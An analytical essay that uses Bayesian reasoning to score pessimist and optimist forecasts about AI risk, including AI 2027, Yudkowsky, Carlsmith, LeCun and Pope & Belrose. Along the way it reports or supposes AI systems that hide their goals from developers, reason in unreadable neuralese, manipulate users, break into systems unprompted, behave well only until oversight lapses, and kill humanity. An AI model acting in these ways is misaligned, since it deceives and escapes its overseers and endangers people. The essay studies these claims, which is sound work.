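In this invented example, both camps write down their models before anyone has built a capable chatbot. The pessimists put most of their weight on sudden self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself and quickly becomes far stronger than humans. They divide the rest between gradual scaling that ends badly and a race in which rival developers neglect safety. The optimists split their weight between slow progress in which AI remains a set of tools and fast but manageable progress. Developers then build capable, mostly helpful agents based on language models.

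| Model | Weight before | Probability given to such agents | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimists: sudden self-improvement | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Pessimists: gradual scaling | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| Pessimists: competitive race | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.21 |
| Optimists: slow, tool-like progress | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Optimists: fast but manageable progress | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.89 |

- Pessimists: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.19.
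- Optimists: 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.225.

The Bayes factor is 1.2, or a quarter of a bit, in favour of the optimists. Among the pessimists' models, the same observation favours gradual scaling over sudden self-improvement by 8 to 1, and among the optimists' it favours fast progress over slow progress by the same factor. On these numbers, the pessimists have lost most of their original reason for worry, but the odds between the camps hardly change, because the optimists had put half their weight on slow progress, which predicted the observation just as badly.

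Predicting a second observation requires the updated weights, as with the second measurement of Mercury. If each model gives it the same likelihood as the first and treats the two as independent, the pessimists assign it a probability of 0.34 instead of 0.19.

### How the estimate of catastrophe moves

The camps' risk estimates can change a lot even if the odds between the camps don't. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 95% under sudden self-improvement, 70% under gradual scaling, 60% under a race, 1% under slow progress and 10% under fast progress, and that the new agents don't change these figures. The pessimists' average falls from 84% to 72%, because weight has moved to models in which catastrophe is less likely. The optimists' average rises from 5.5% to 9%.

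Someone who began with even odds between the camps would lower their overall estimate from 45% to 38%. Most of that drop comes from shifts within the camps, since the estimate would still have fallen to 40% if the odds between the camps had stayed even. Someone who began 90% confident in the optimists would instead raise their estimate from about 13% to 14%. These two people update in opposite directions on the same news, even though they agree about every model's likelihood and risk.

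An estimate can also rise just because a harmless alternative is ruled out, as the sceptic's stall was in an earlier example. Carlsmith compares this to a boat trip with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill you. If a sign would have told you that there was no waterfall, and you see no sign, your risk rises from 8% to 10%.

People can use the same arithmetic to discover that they don't believe their own overall estimate. Carlsmith once put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of sufficiently advanced and agentic AI by then at 65%, which implied a risk of only about 8% if such systems arrived. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant when he saw them, and concluded that 5% had been too low.

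### How far a mixture can fall behind

A camp that spreads its weight over several models does worse than its best model, but only by a limited amount. Let $D$ be the whole series of results and $M_j$ any model in the camp. None of the terms in the camp's average can be negative, so the average is at least as large as the term for $M_j$:

$$P(D\mid\text{camp})\;\ge\;w_j\,P(D\mid M_j)$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

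$$\log_2 P(D\mid M_j)-\log_2 P(D\mid\text{camp})\;\le\;\log_2\frac{1}{w_j}$$

The left side is the number of bits by which the camp trails the model. Researchers who study ways of combining forecasts call this regret. A camp that gave its best model a starting weight of 0.5 can trail it by at most one bit, and a starting weight of 0.1 allows at most 3.3 bits. The limit does not depend on the number of results, and it holds even if every model in the camp is wrong.

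In *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration*, Hore, Wang and Ramdas (2026) prove the same limit for a forecaster who predicts one result at a time and updates the weights after each one. By the chain rule, the product of those predictions is the camp's probability for the whole series.

In the example, gradual scaling and the race made the same prediction, so we can count them as one model with a weight of 0.4. The pessimists can never trail this combined model by more than 1.32 bits. They fell 1.07 bits behind it on the first observation, so they can fall at most 0.25 bits further behind.

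More data may therefore not decide between the camps. Suppose gradual scaling, the race and fast but manageable progress keep making identical predictions about everything before a catastrophe, while the other two models keep failing. The pessimists' likelihood approaches 0.4 times that of each surviving model, and the optimists' approaches 0.5 times. The Bayes factor then levels off at 1.25 in favour of the optimists, however many results come in.

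A camp can also limit how far it falls behind a rival by giving 1% weight to a model that predicts whatever the rival predicts. It can then never fall more than about 6.6 bits behind, and if its other models turn out to be right, the precaution lowers its score by only about 0.01 bits. But if the camp predicted a result only by copying its rival, that result is no reason to prefer the camp's view of the catastrophe.

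### Models added after the data

The limit applies only to models that had some weight before the data came in. A model that nobody had thought of has a weight of zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise it. But people do think of new models, usually because the old ones have failed.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, suggest keeping a catch-all hypothesis, meaning "none of the theories so far", and taking the probability of each new theory from it. The odds among the older theories stay the same. In their example, a food inspector thinks each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. She tests five dishes, all come up positive, and it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated.

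Five positives are certain if the strips are contaminated, but have a probability of 1 in 3,125 if the kitchen is careless. Even if she would have called contamination 1,000 times less likely than a careless kitchen before the tests, it is now about three times as likely. It seems right to count the old tests here, because contaminated strips are an ordinary hazard with a small but definite prior, and nobody has to adjust the hypothesis to fit the results.

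Adding a new story about AI is rarely so harmless. Suppose the pessimists had believed only in sudden self-improvement, and so gave language-based agents a probability of 0.05. After such agents appear, the likelihood ratio favors the optimists by 4.5 to 1. One pessimist then writes a story in which these agents lead to disaster, which gives the observation a probability of 1. If the camp gives this story half its weight and pretends it was there from the start, the camp's likelihood rises to 0.525 and the ratio favors the pessimists by 2.3 to 1.

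Starkman, Trotta and Vaudrevange (2009), in *The Virtues of Frugality*, object that this uses the data twice, first to give the new model a prior and then to score it. They recommend giving the new model a prior and calculating its odds only from later data. As a warning, they cite cosmology in the 1990s, when observations suggested that the universe had only about 0.3 of the density needed to make space flat. The usual theory of inflation, a burst of rapid expansion in the early universe, predicted about the full density, so theorists devised more complicated versions that allowed 0.3. Later measurements found about the full density, and the new versions became nearly obsolete.

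Some late models do survive new data. Starkman and colleagues also discuss dark energy, where theorists narrowed the range they expected for a physical constant after observers found it to be tiny but not zero. In a simplified calculation, the old range favoured exactly zero by a factor of about $10^{115}$, and the new range favoured a small positive value by about $10^4$. Independent observations later supported the positive value. Before then, the revised range had looked as convenient as the revised theory of inflation, and only new data could distinguish them.

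Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, show that a model tailored to the data can start with a small prior and still reach a much larger posterior. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a typical series of ten tosses has a probability of about 4% under the true hypothesis. A hypothesis written afterwards to match the series exactly gives that series a probability of 100%, so a prior of 1 in 200 is enough to raise the hypothesis's posterior above 10%. They prove that an endless supply of such hypotheses can keep a Bayesian from ever settling on the truth, even if the true hypothesis is already on the list and the priors for all new hypotheses come from a limited reserve.

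Their remedy is to treat a new model as if it had predicted the old data exactly as well as the reasoner did. The old data then leave its weight unchanged, and only later results can raise or lower it. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) uses the same method to combine forecasters who join at different times. With one of the paper's weighting schemes, a combination that adds a single forecaster in round 10 will trail that forecaster by at most 5.8 bits between then and round 100.

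A gentler approach is to reduce the new model's weight according to how many other models its author could have written. Suppose the pessimists could have tailored a story equally well to any of 16 possible outcomes. If they had declared all 16 stories in advance, they would have had to split the weight among them, so the story that turned out to fit should get only a sixteenth of it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) applies a related penalty through the prior. A hypothesis with the data written into it needs a longer program, so it starts with a lower prior.

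| How the pessimists' second model enters | Their likelihood for language-based agents | Bayes factor against the optimists' 0.225 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual scaling, declared beforehand with weight 0.1 | 0.085 | 2.6 for the optimists |
| Tailored story, backdated with weight 0.5 | 0.525 | 2.3 for the pessimists |
| The same story, charged as one of 16 | 0.056 | 4 for the optimists |
| The same story, with no credit for old data | 0.05 | 4.5 for the optimists |

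Giving new models no credit for old data would be too harsh on the food inspector, whose five positive tests are excellent evidence of contamination. I would still use that rule for the AI camps, because the people writing the new models know the results and want their side to look right. A true model added late takes longer to earn credit under this rule, but it can still do so by predicting later data well.

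Whether the timing matters depends on how the story came about. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (Mortera and Thompson, 2025) analyses a murder case in which the defendant says that the killer was Samoan. About 1% of local people are Samoan, and DNA from the scene also points to a Samoan. If the defendant spoke before learning of the DNA report, the probability of guilt is 36%. If he already knew about it, the probability is over 90%, because a guilty man would then have told the same story. The order makes no difference to other evidence, such as the blood on his clothes.

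A pessimist who explains language models after they arrive is in the same position as the defendant who had read the report. So is an optimist who concludes, after fast progress has happened, that it was always going to be manageable.

### Who belongs to a camp

One pessimist's failed prediction may greatly reduce the weight of that person's model within the camp but barely lower the camp's likelihood. Suppose a well-known pessimist's model has 10% of the camp's weight and assigned only 1% probability to what happened, while the rest of the camp assigned it 40%. The camp's likelihood is then 0.361 instead of 0.4, a loss of 0.15 bits. The pessimist's share of the camp's weight falls from 10% to 0.3%.

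The same holds for successes. If a model with 5% of the weight assigned 90% probability to a surprising result and the other models assigned it 10%, the camp can claim only the mixture's likelihood of 0.14, not the 90%.

A writer's fame is a poor guide to how much weight their argument has in a camp's mixture. A widely quoted writer may have few followers on the disputed point. But many pessimists may have taken their confidence from that one writer's argument, even if they never made a forecast themselves. In that case the argument has far more than 10% of the weight, and its failure lowers the camp's credibility accordingly.

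Weighting by the number of models is no better than weighting by the number of followers. If a pessimist lists sudden self-improvement once and gradual scaling in ten slightly different versions, and gives all 11 equal weight, the camp's likelihood for language-based agents rises from 0.19 to 0.37. The versions of a model should share the weight that the model had before it was split.

People also change sides. If everyone who believed in sudden self-improvement leaves the pessimists after language models succeed, those who remain can truthfully report that their own models assigned the result a 40% probability. But the camp's record also includes the predictions of those who left. A fair score should use the membership and weights from when the predictions were made, and apply the same rule to optimists who have quietly dropped their belief in slow progress.

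For old disputes, nobody recorded the weights. The best a scorer can do is to try several, as with an uncertain prior width. Keep the optimists at 0.225, and let the pessimists' weight on sudden self-improvement vary, with the remainder on their other two models:

| Pessimists' weight on sudden self-improvement | Their likelihood | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.295 | 1.3 for the pessimists |
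| 0.6 | 0.19 | 1.2 for the optimists |
| 0.9 | 0.085 | 2.6 for the optimists |
| 0.99 | 0.054 | 4.2 for the optimists |

On these likelihoods, a critic who shows that nearly all pessimists relied on sudden self-improvement has about two bits of evidence against the camp. The critic needs to establish what pessimists in general believed at the time, and quotations from one prominent pessimist are not enough.

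## How sharp the pessimists' stated models are

Several people who warn about AI have published claims with dates attached, which others can now check. Some are about how fast AI will improve, some about what goals AI systems will have, and some about whether humanity will survive. Being right about speed is only weak evidence that someone is right about goals or survival, because many optimists also expect fast progress.

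### A sudden leap by one project

In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky said that AI would probably at some point make a fast and "local" leap in ability. The leap would take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" and happen inside one project, leaving everyone else far behind. Hanson expected many teams to advance together, buying and copying one another's improvements. Yudkowsky gave no date or number.

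Yudkowsky developed the reasoning in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). An AI that is good at designing AI can improve itself, then use its improved abilities to do so again. Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how much each round of improvement adds. The gains can come from more computing power or from better algorithms. Yudkowsky emphasized algorithms, since an AI could rewrite its own code without waiting for anyone to make more chips. That made it plausible that a small group could be the first to reach an intelligence explosion.

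Progress so far looks more like Hanson's picture. GPT-4 took about 67 times as much computation to train as GPT-3, according to figures in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* credits better algorithms with about half of current progress. But large companies with huge data centres have made most of the advances, and in February 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, estimated that the top American companies were no more than two months apart.

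Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that the leap was always supposed to come later, once AI could do AI research. They can also cite AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in 2017 and within three days surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have lost money betting against such rapid gains, because reality had turned out more extreme than his side of the debate. By his own account, then, he did not predict this result, so his theory should get credit only for the probability it gave such a result beforehand, and nobody knows what that was.

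The 2013 paper proposed resolving this by having each side write down how it thought returns depend on investment, and then say which of the possible curves history had already ruled out. Yudkowsky left this as the next step. Years of gradual progress by several competing companies are probably some evidence against a local leap, but without that step nobody can say how many bits of evidence they provide.

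### Kokotajlo's story of 2021

In August 2021, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of AI development. It described what he found plausible and attached no probabilities to events. Kokotajlo and colleagues later credited it with four successes, all more than a year before ChatGPT:

- chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers
- inference scaling, which means spending more computation on each answer
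- sweeping American controls on exports of AI chips
- training runs that cost $100 million.

They also say it got many things wrong. For example, the story had AI matching expert players of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already among the top 10% of players in an online league in November 2022. The story also gave AI propaganda a large part in politics. The blog Second Thoughts quotes one of the *AI 2027* authors as later acknowledging that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

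Kokotajlo's co-authors picked the four successes after the event, so the forecaster's dilemma applies. A few of the successes could still count in his favor. If Kokotajlo would have given the export controls a 30% probability in 2021 and most informed people would have given them 5%, his prediction scored 2.6 bits better than theirs. An evaluator would have to estimate both probabilities for every claim in the story, including the failures.

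None of the four successful predictions is about the goals of AI systems. An optimist who expected rapid but manageable progress could have made all four.

### *AI 2027* and its own authors' doubts

*AI 2027* appeared on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo wrote it with the leading competitive forecaster Eli Lifland, the blogger Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027 and one that is better than any human at everything by the end of that year.

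The forecast behind this story was much less sharp than the story makes it look. Its writers said that 2027 was the most likely year and that their medians (the dates they thought equally likely to be too early or too late) were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the superhuman programmer was 2030. In the story, AI takes about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone, but the writers thought this could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, a range from ten weeks to five years.

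In episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a detailed scenario gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if any particular one is unlikely. A critic who treats every date in the story as a confident prediction therefore assumes a narrower range than its writers held, and a supporter who cites only the dates that turn out right makes the same mistake in the writers' favour.

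### Grading the 2025 predictions

Ten months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events.

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
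| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They concluded that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The estimate depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, whereas the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They used the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they thought deserved less weight. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75% based on further data.

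An error in the scenario's published graph changes its grade on one measurement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a coding task by how long it takes a person, and estimates the length that an AI completes 80% of the time. That length had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the scenario's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve on the graph. Readers who judged the scenario by what it showed them in April 2025 would reasonably use 0.66.

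Critics also dispute what belongs in the total. One critic objected on Second Thoughts that the 65% relied on measures other than AI ability, such as revenue. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction since the grading. The poor grade for how much AI speeds up AI research came mostly from a revised estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start.

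However, a measure of pace does not give a likelihood. The coding-test score rose 2.5 points from 72%, while the scenario had predicted a rise of 13 points, to 85%. The strength of this miss as evidence depends on the forecast's spread around 85%, which the scenario did not give. Suppose a rival forecast was centered on 74.5%, and both forecasts were bell curves with the same standard deviation. The result would favor the rival by 3.2 bits if the standard deviation were 5 points, but by only 0.8 bits if it were 10. Many other forecasts for this test were also too high, so the miss is only weak evidence for them over the scenario.

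*ai 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* describes an independent attempt at grading the predictions. Each prediction has a page with evidence on both sides and a note on what would change its status, which is a good safeguard against generous grading. But the labels "on track" and "behind" don't show how surprising a result was, so they can't be turned into bits either.

Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions for 2025 held up, including that agents able to use a computer would appear but struggle to attract many users. Some of the descriptions were already true when the scenario was published. One doubtful case is the prediction that chatbots in real use would not misbehave as extremely as they had in 2023 and 2024 unless a user provoked them. Grok later called itself MechaHitler. The AI Futures Project called this a potential counterexample but did not decide whether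 it counts, because users' prompts were partly responsible. If it does count, the scenario's prediction about chatbot behaviour was too optimistic.

### Revisions in both directions

The *AI 2027* forecasters have revised their dates repeatedly. In July 2025 they pushed back the median for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. By early 2026, Kokotajlo expected full automation of coding in 2029 and Lifland expected it in the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again in August.

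The largest change came in November, after METR spent 11 weeks studying AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

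On this result, the 2025 scenario did well on speed, but the forecasts that had replaced it did badly. In August, even the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts, Kokotajlo's, gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. A rival who had given it 20% would have scored at least 2.3 bits better than him. Scorers should use each forecaster's last statement before a result, which here is the August forecast. Citing only the 2025 scenario as vindicated means choosing between Kokotajlo's forecasts after seeing which one did better.

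The result is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. An acceleration at the low end of the range may not have been surprising at all under the August forecast.

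Anthropic's July 2026 safety policy helps here by fixing a threshold in advance. It defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report.

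### What AI systems will want

The case for alien motives in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on an analogy with evolution. *IABIED Book Review*, which summarises the arguments on both sides, explains the analogy at length. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but it produced people who like sweet food and sex, and who now eat calorie-free sweeteners and use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AIs alien drives in much the same way.

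In 2022, researchers showed such a mismatch on a small scale by training an AI on a video game called CoinRun, in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. A 2019 paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, had already explained why training can't distinguish between two goals that produce the same behaviour, so the experiment supports a mechanism that pessimists described in advance. But they claimed only that such mismatches can occur, which rules out very little. Optimists can accept that claim and still expect developers to catch most of the mismatches.

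Yudkowsky and Soares are more definite about where to look. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they recommend examining AIs in strange and high-pressure situations. They also say that nobody has managed to prevent jailbreaking (using unusual prompts to make a model ignore its rules), and that the best jailbreakers often succeed within hours of a release. They could easily turn this into a forecast for the next model, with a probability and a deadline, but they don't. Nor do they say what rate of misbehaviour would make them reconsider.

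They also warn against assuming that lessons from language models will carry over to superintelligence, since AIs might rewrite themselves or a breakthrough might produce a quite different kind of system. The caution is reasonable, but it applies to evidence of bad behaviour in language models as much as to evidence of good behaviour.

The most serious dispute about reinterpretation concerns human values. In 2023, Barnett argued that MIRI had treated it as very hard, in its older writing, to give a machine a usable account of what people value, and that GPT-4 could already distinguish good outcomes from bad about as well as most people. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI answered that they had always expected a powerful AI to understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it care about them. A 2013 post by Rob Bensinger, a long-time MIRI employee, titled *The genie knows, but doesn't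 care*, supports their account.

That post is good evidence that the distinction was not invented to explain away chatbots. It doesn't fully answer Barnett, who was arguing about how hard it would be to specify values, whatever the AI understood. If the defenders are right about what MIRI meant, GPT-4's grasp of ethics doesn't count against the theory, but the claim about caring hasn't yet been tested in a comparable way. Yudkowsky and Soares offer chatbots that feed users' delusions as early evidence for that claim, because the same models will say, if asked, that this is harmful. They concede that a model might instead lose access to that knowledge hours into a conversation, which would be a failure of ability.

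*AI 2027* goes further in saying what would count against its account of motives. In the scenario, OpenBrain's AI in April 2027 mostly tries to look good to the company and is not plotting against anyone. Its successors acquire aims of their own and hide them. By about April 2027, developers have also switched to "neuralese", in which models reason in strings of numbers that people can't read. *AI 2027* says that if the AIs that first automate research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story should be "importantly different and more optimistic". On AXRP, Lifland recalled a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% for the particular goals that the story gives its AI, so learning that those goals were wrong would surprise him only a little.

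### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, states the pessimists' argument as a series of premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true. All the probabilities refer to the period up to 2070. Carlsmith is not a pessimist in the sense used here, because he has put the risk well below 50%.

| Premise | Probability | Subject |
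|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI that is powerful, plans ahead and understands its situation | 65% | Speed |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | Speed |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to use | 40% | Motives |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways | 65% | Motives |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Outcome |
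| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Outcome |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for his six premises gives an estimate of 5%. If the two premises about speed come true, the estimate doubles to 10%, the product of the other four probabilities.

The premises rule out few outcomes. If powerful AI arrives by 2070, a forecaster who gave it a 65% chance scores 0.6 bits worse than one who was certain it would. If it doesn't, the forecaster scores 1.5 bits worse than one who was certain it wouldn't. Its arrival could also be recorded decades before 2070, while non-arrival can't be confirmed until then.

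A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten also suggested that Carlsmith's figure may have been only 5% because social pressure led him to settle on a respectable conclusion first. If so, he would have adjusted other inputs to keep that conclusion had one come out differently, and the individual probabilities would be poor evidence of what he thought about each premise. He raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

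Carlsmith's later *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) derives a limit from Bayes' rule. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Someone at 5% should therefore see at most a one-in-eight chance of ever reaching 40%. A single doubling, like Carlsmith's own, is unremarkable. But if a group of people all start at 5% and mostly end up at 40%, they must have started too low, unless they all got the same unlucky surprise.

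The essay also lists fears that had begun to come true by 2023. Microsoft's chief executive had announced a race with Google, Microsoft's Bing chatbot had tried to manipulate people, and enthusiasts had released AI agents onto the internet. Carlsmith declined to settle who had predicted what, but he noted that the public had been more sympathetic to the pessimists' concerns than some of them had expected.

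### The final outcome

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that if anyone builds a superintelligence using methods and understanding remotely like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this outcome easy to predict, but the date and the path hard.

The thesis is very sharp because it excludes every future in which people survive a superintelligence built in this way. One such outcome would refute it, but nobody has built such a superintelligence yet, so the prediction is untested.

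The terms "superintelligent" and "remotely like" in Yudkowsky and Soares's claim need definitions before anyone knows the result. If people build something that its makers call superintelligent and survive, defenders of the claim could say that the system was not strong enough, or that its methods were no longer remotely like those of 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares could make the second defense less suspect by stating now which changes in method would put a system outside their claim.

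*IABIED Book Review* defends the pessimists' confidence by comparing it to a lottery, where you can be almost sure your numbers won't come up even though you have no idea which ones will. The comparison works only if training picks an AI's goals much as a lottery picks numbers, and if humans would survive only a tiny share of the possible goals. Optimists think training is far more likely than that to produce goals humans would survive. The pessimists' confidence about the outcome therefore depends on their claims about AI motives, for which the evidence is still weak.

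*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, AIs release biological weapons in mid-2030 and kill almost everyone. In the other, developers slow down and humanity survives. The scenario as a whole therefore excludes neither result. In the deadly ending, the AIs seem benevolent until the attack, so good behaviour through 2029 would fit that ending as well as it fits an optimist's forecast. The deadly ending and the optimist's forecast differ on whether researchers at the leading company catch an AI lying to them in 2027.

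| | Speed of progress | Motives | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sharp and tested** | Kokotajlo's 2025 date for expert Diplomacy play (about three years late); the August 2026 forecast of under 4% for a 1.7-fold speed-up (missed, if METR's central estimate is right) | None | None |
| **Sharp and untested** | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | None | Death of everyone if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's |
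| **Diffuse** | *AI 2027*'s range of ten weeks to five years for the final leap; Carlsmith's 65% for powerful AI by 2070 | Carlsmith's 40% and 65%; Lifland's 10–20% for one set of AI goals | Carlsmith's 40% for humanity losing power |
| **Not yet definite** | Yudkowsky's local leap; *AI 2027*'s figures for 2025, which have no stated spread | Alien drives that show themselves in unusual conditions | *AI 2027*'s two endings, which have no stated probabilities |

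## How sharp the optimists' stated models are

Optimists who expect slow progress and those who expect fast but manageable progress need separate scores, because rapid progress counts against the first group and may support the second.

### A limit that language models passed

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks machines will one day be smarter than people, but that language models won't be. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun said that if you push a table, anything lying on it moves too, and that no text explains this. He concluded that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. This was a sharp prediction, and it failed, because language models were answering such questions correctly by 2023. If "never" meant 99%, and a rival gave even odds, LeCun's prediction scored 5.6 bits worse than the rival's.

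In lectures from 2023, LeCun made a more general argument. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a chance $e$ of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from, and the errors are independent. An answer of $n$ tokens is then right with probability

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

If the chance of error per token, $e$, is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens is almost never right. LeCun's argument holds only if a model can't notice and correct its own mistakes, and it predicts nothing definite without a value for $e$. METR has found AI completing steadily longer tasks, so either $e$ keeps falling or models do correct their mistakes. LeCun said the problem was not fixable without a major redesign, but a defender could now say that training models to reason at length was a major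 redesign. That would protect his argument from refutation, just as the phrase "remotely like" protects Yudkowsky and Soares's.

### A 1% risk and what it requires

The progress that counted against LeCun's forecast helps a different kind of optimist. In "AI is easy to control" (2023), the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. One of their main reasons is that developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts all those numbers to improve performance. They argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill you, gradient descent would dismantle the circuits responsible and reuse them for something useful.

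Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, replied that the argument would fail if developers trained future AI very differently from language models. He expects future AI to be more like a brain, and people can harbour a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. He also expects future AI to keep learning as it works, so an experiment on yesterday's system might not apply to today's. But he said that if powerful AI turns out to resemble language models, many of the essay's optimistic claims seem plausible to him, as do some more pessimistic ones. By that reasoning, the continued success of language models should make Byrnes somewhat more hopeful.

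Byrnes asked Pope and Belrose to agree in advance to disavow their essay if the most powerful AI came from a different kind of training. Belrose refused, writing in the discussion under Byrnes's post that the arguments hold for a very wide range of systems, as long as developers align them by adjusting their internals directly. This makes the view easier to test, because bad behaviour in many more kinds of AI can now count against it, and Belrose can't dismiss that behaviour by saying the system wasn't a language model.

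The 1% figure has no date, and survival would favour it over Carlsmith's 10% by only 1.1 to 1. But people can examine some of its implications sooner. Suppose there is a 20% chance that developers will train powerful AI quite differently from language models. Even if AI that resembles language models is perfectly safe, the overall risk can be 1% only if the risk from the different kind is at most 5%. Byrnes thinks that risk is far higher. Even if the technical problem of control had an easy solution, he would expect somebody to build an AI that strongly pursues some goal without close supervision.

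Pope and Belrose also expect each generation of controllable AIs to help control the next, and think this can continue indefinitely. For the total risk to stay at 1%, the average failure rate per handover could be no more than 0.05% over 20 generations, or 0.005% over 200. A few clear failures would therefore be strong evidence against the 1% estimate, but only if someone had first defined what counts as a failed handover.

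Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted the argument if each generation can make the next one aligned in a fairly strong sense. It doesn't necessarily work for weaker kinds of control, in which safeguards stop AIs from causing a catastrophe while people get useful work out of them. For example, every AI smarter than humans might behave well until its tasks became too hard for humans to oversee, so all the handovers before that point would look successful.

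Pope and Belrose's claim about jailbreaks excludes even less. Pessimists cite jailbreaks as evidence that AIs are hard to control. Pope and Belrose answer that a jailbreak is itself a method of control, and a commenter explained that it takes a human to carry one out. On this view, the developer controls a model that resists jailbreaks and the user controls one that doesn't, so either result supports "easy to control". Only an AI that neither of them could steer would count against the claim. The Claude models that broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026 came closer to that, since nobody had asked them to attack real companies.

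### Effects that take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are optimists who expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, because companies have to build products and institutions have to change how they work. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity, which took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to show up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor call their slow timeline for AI the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

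The thesis is mostly about how AI is used, and it allows for fast improvement in the models. Some readers moved towards the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these readers might have misunderstood it. The warning is consistent with the thesis, because if a strong new model wouldn't count against it, a weak one can't count much in its favour. Test scores therefore have little bearing on the thesis.

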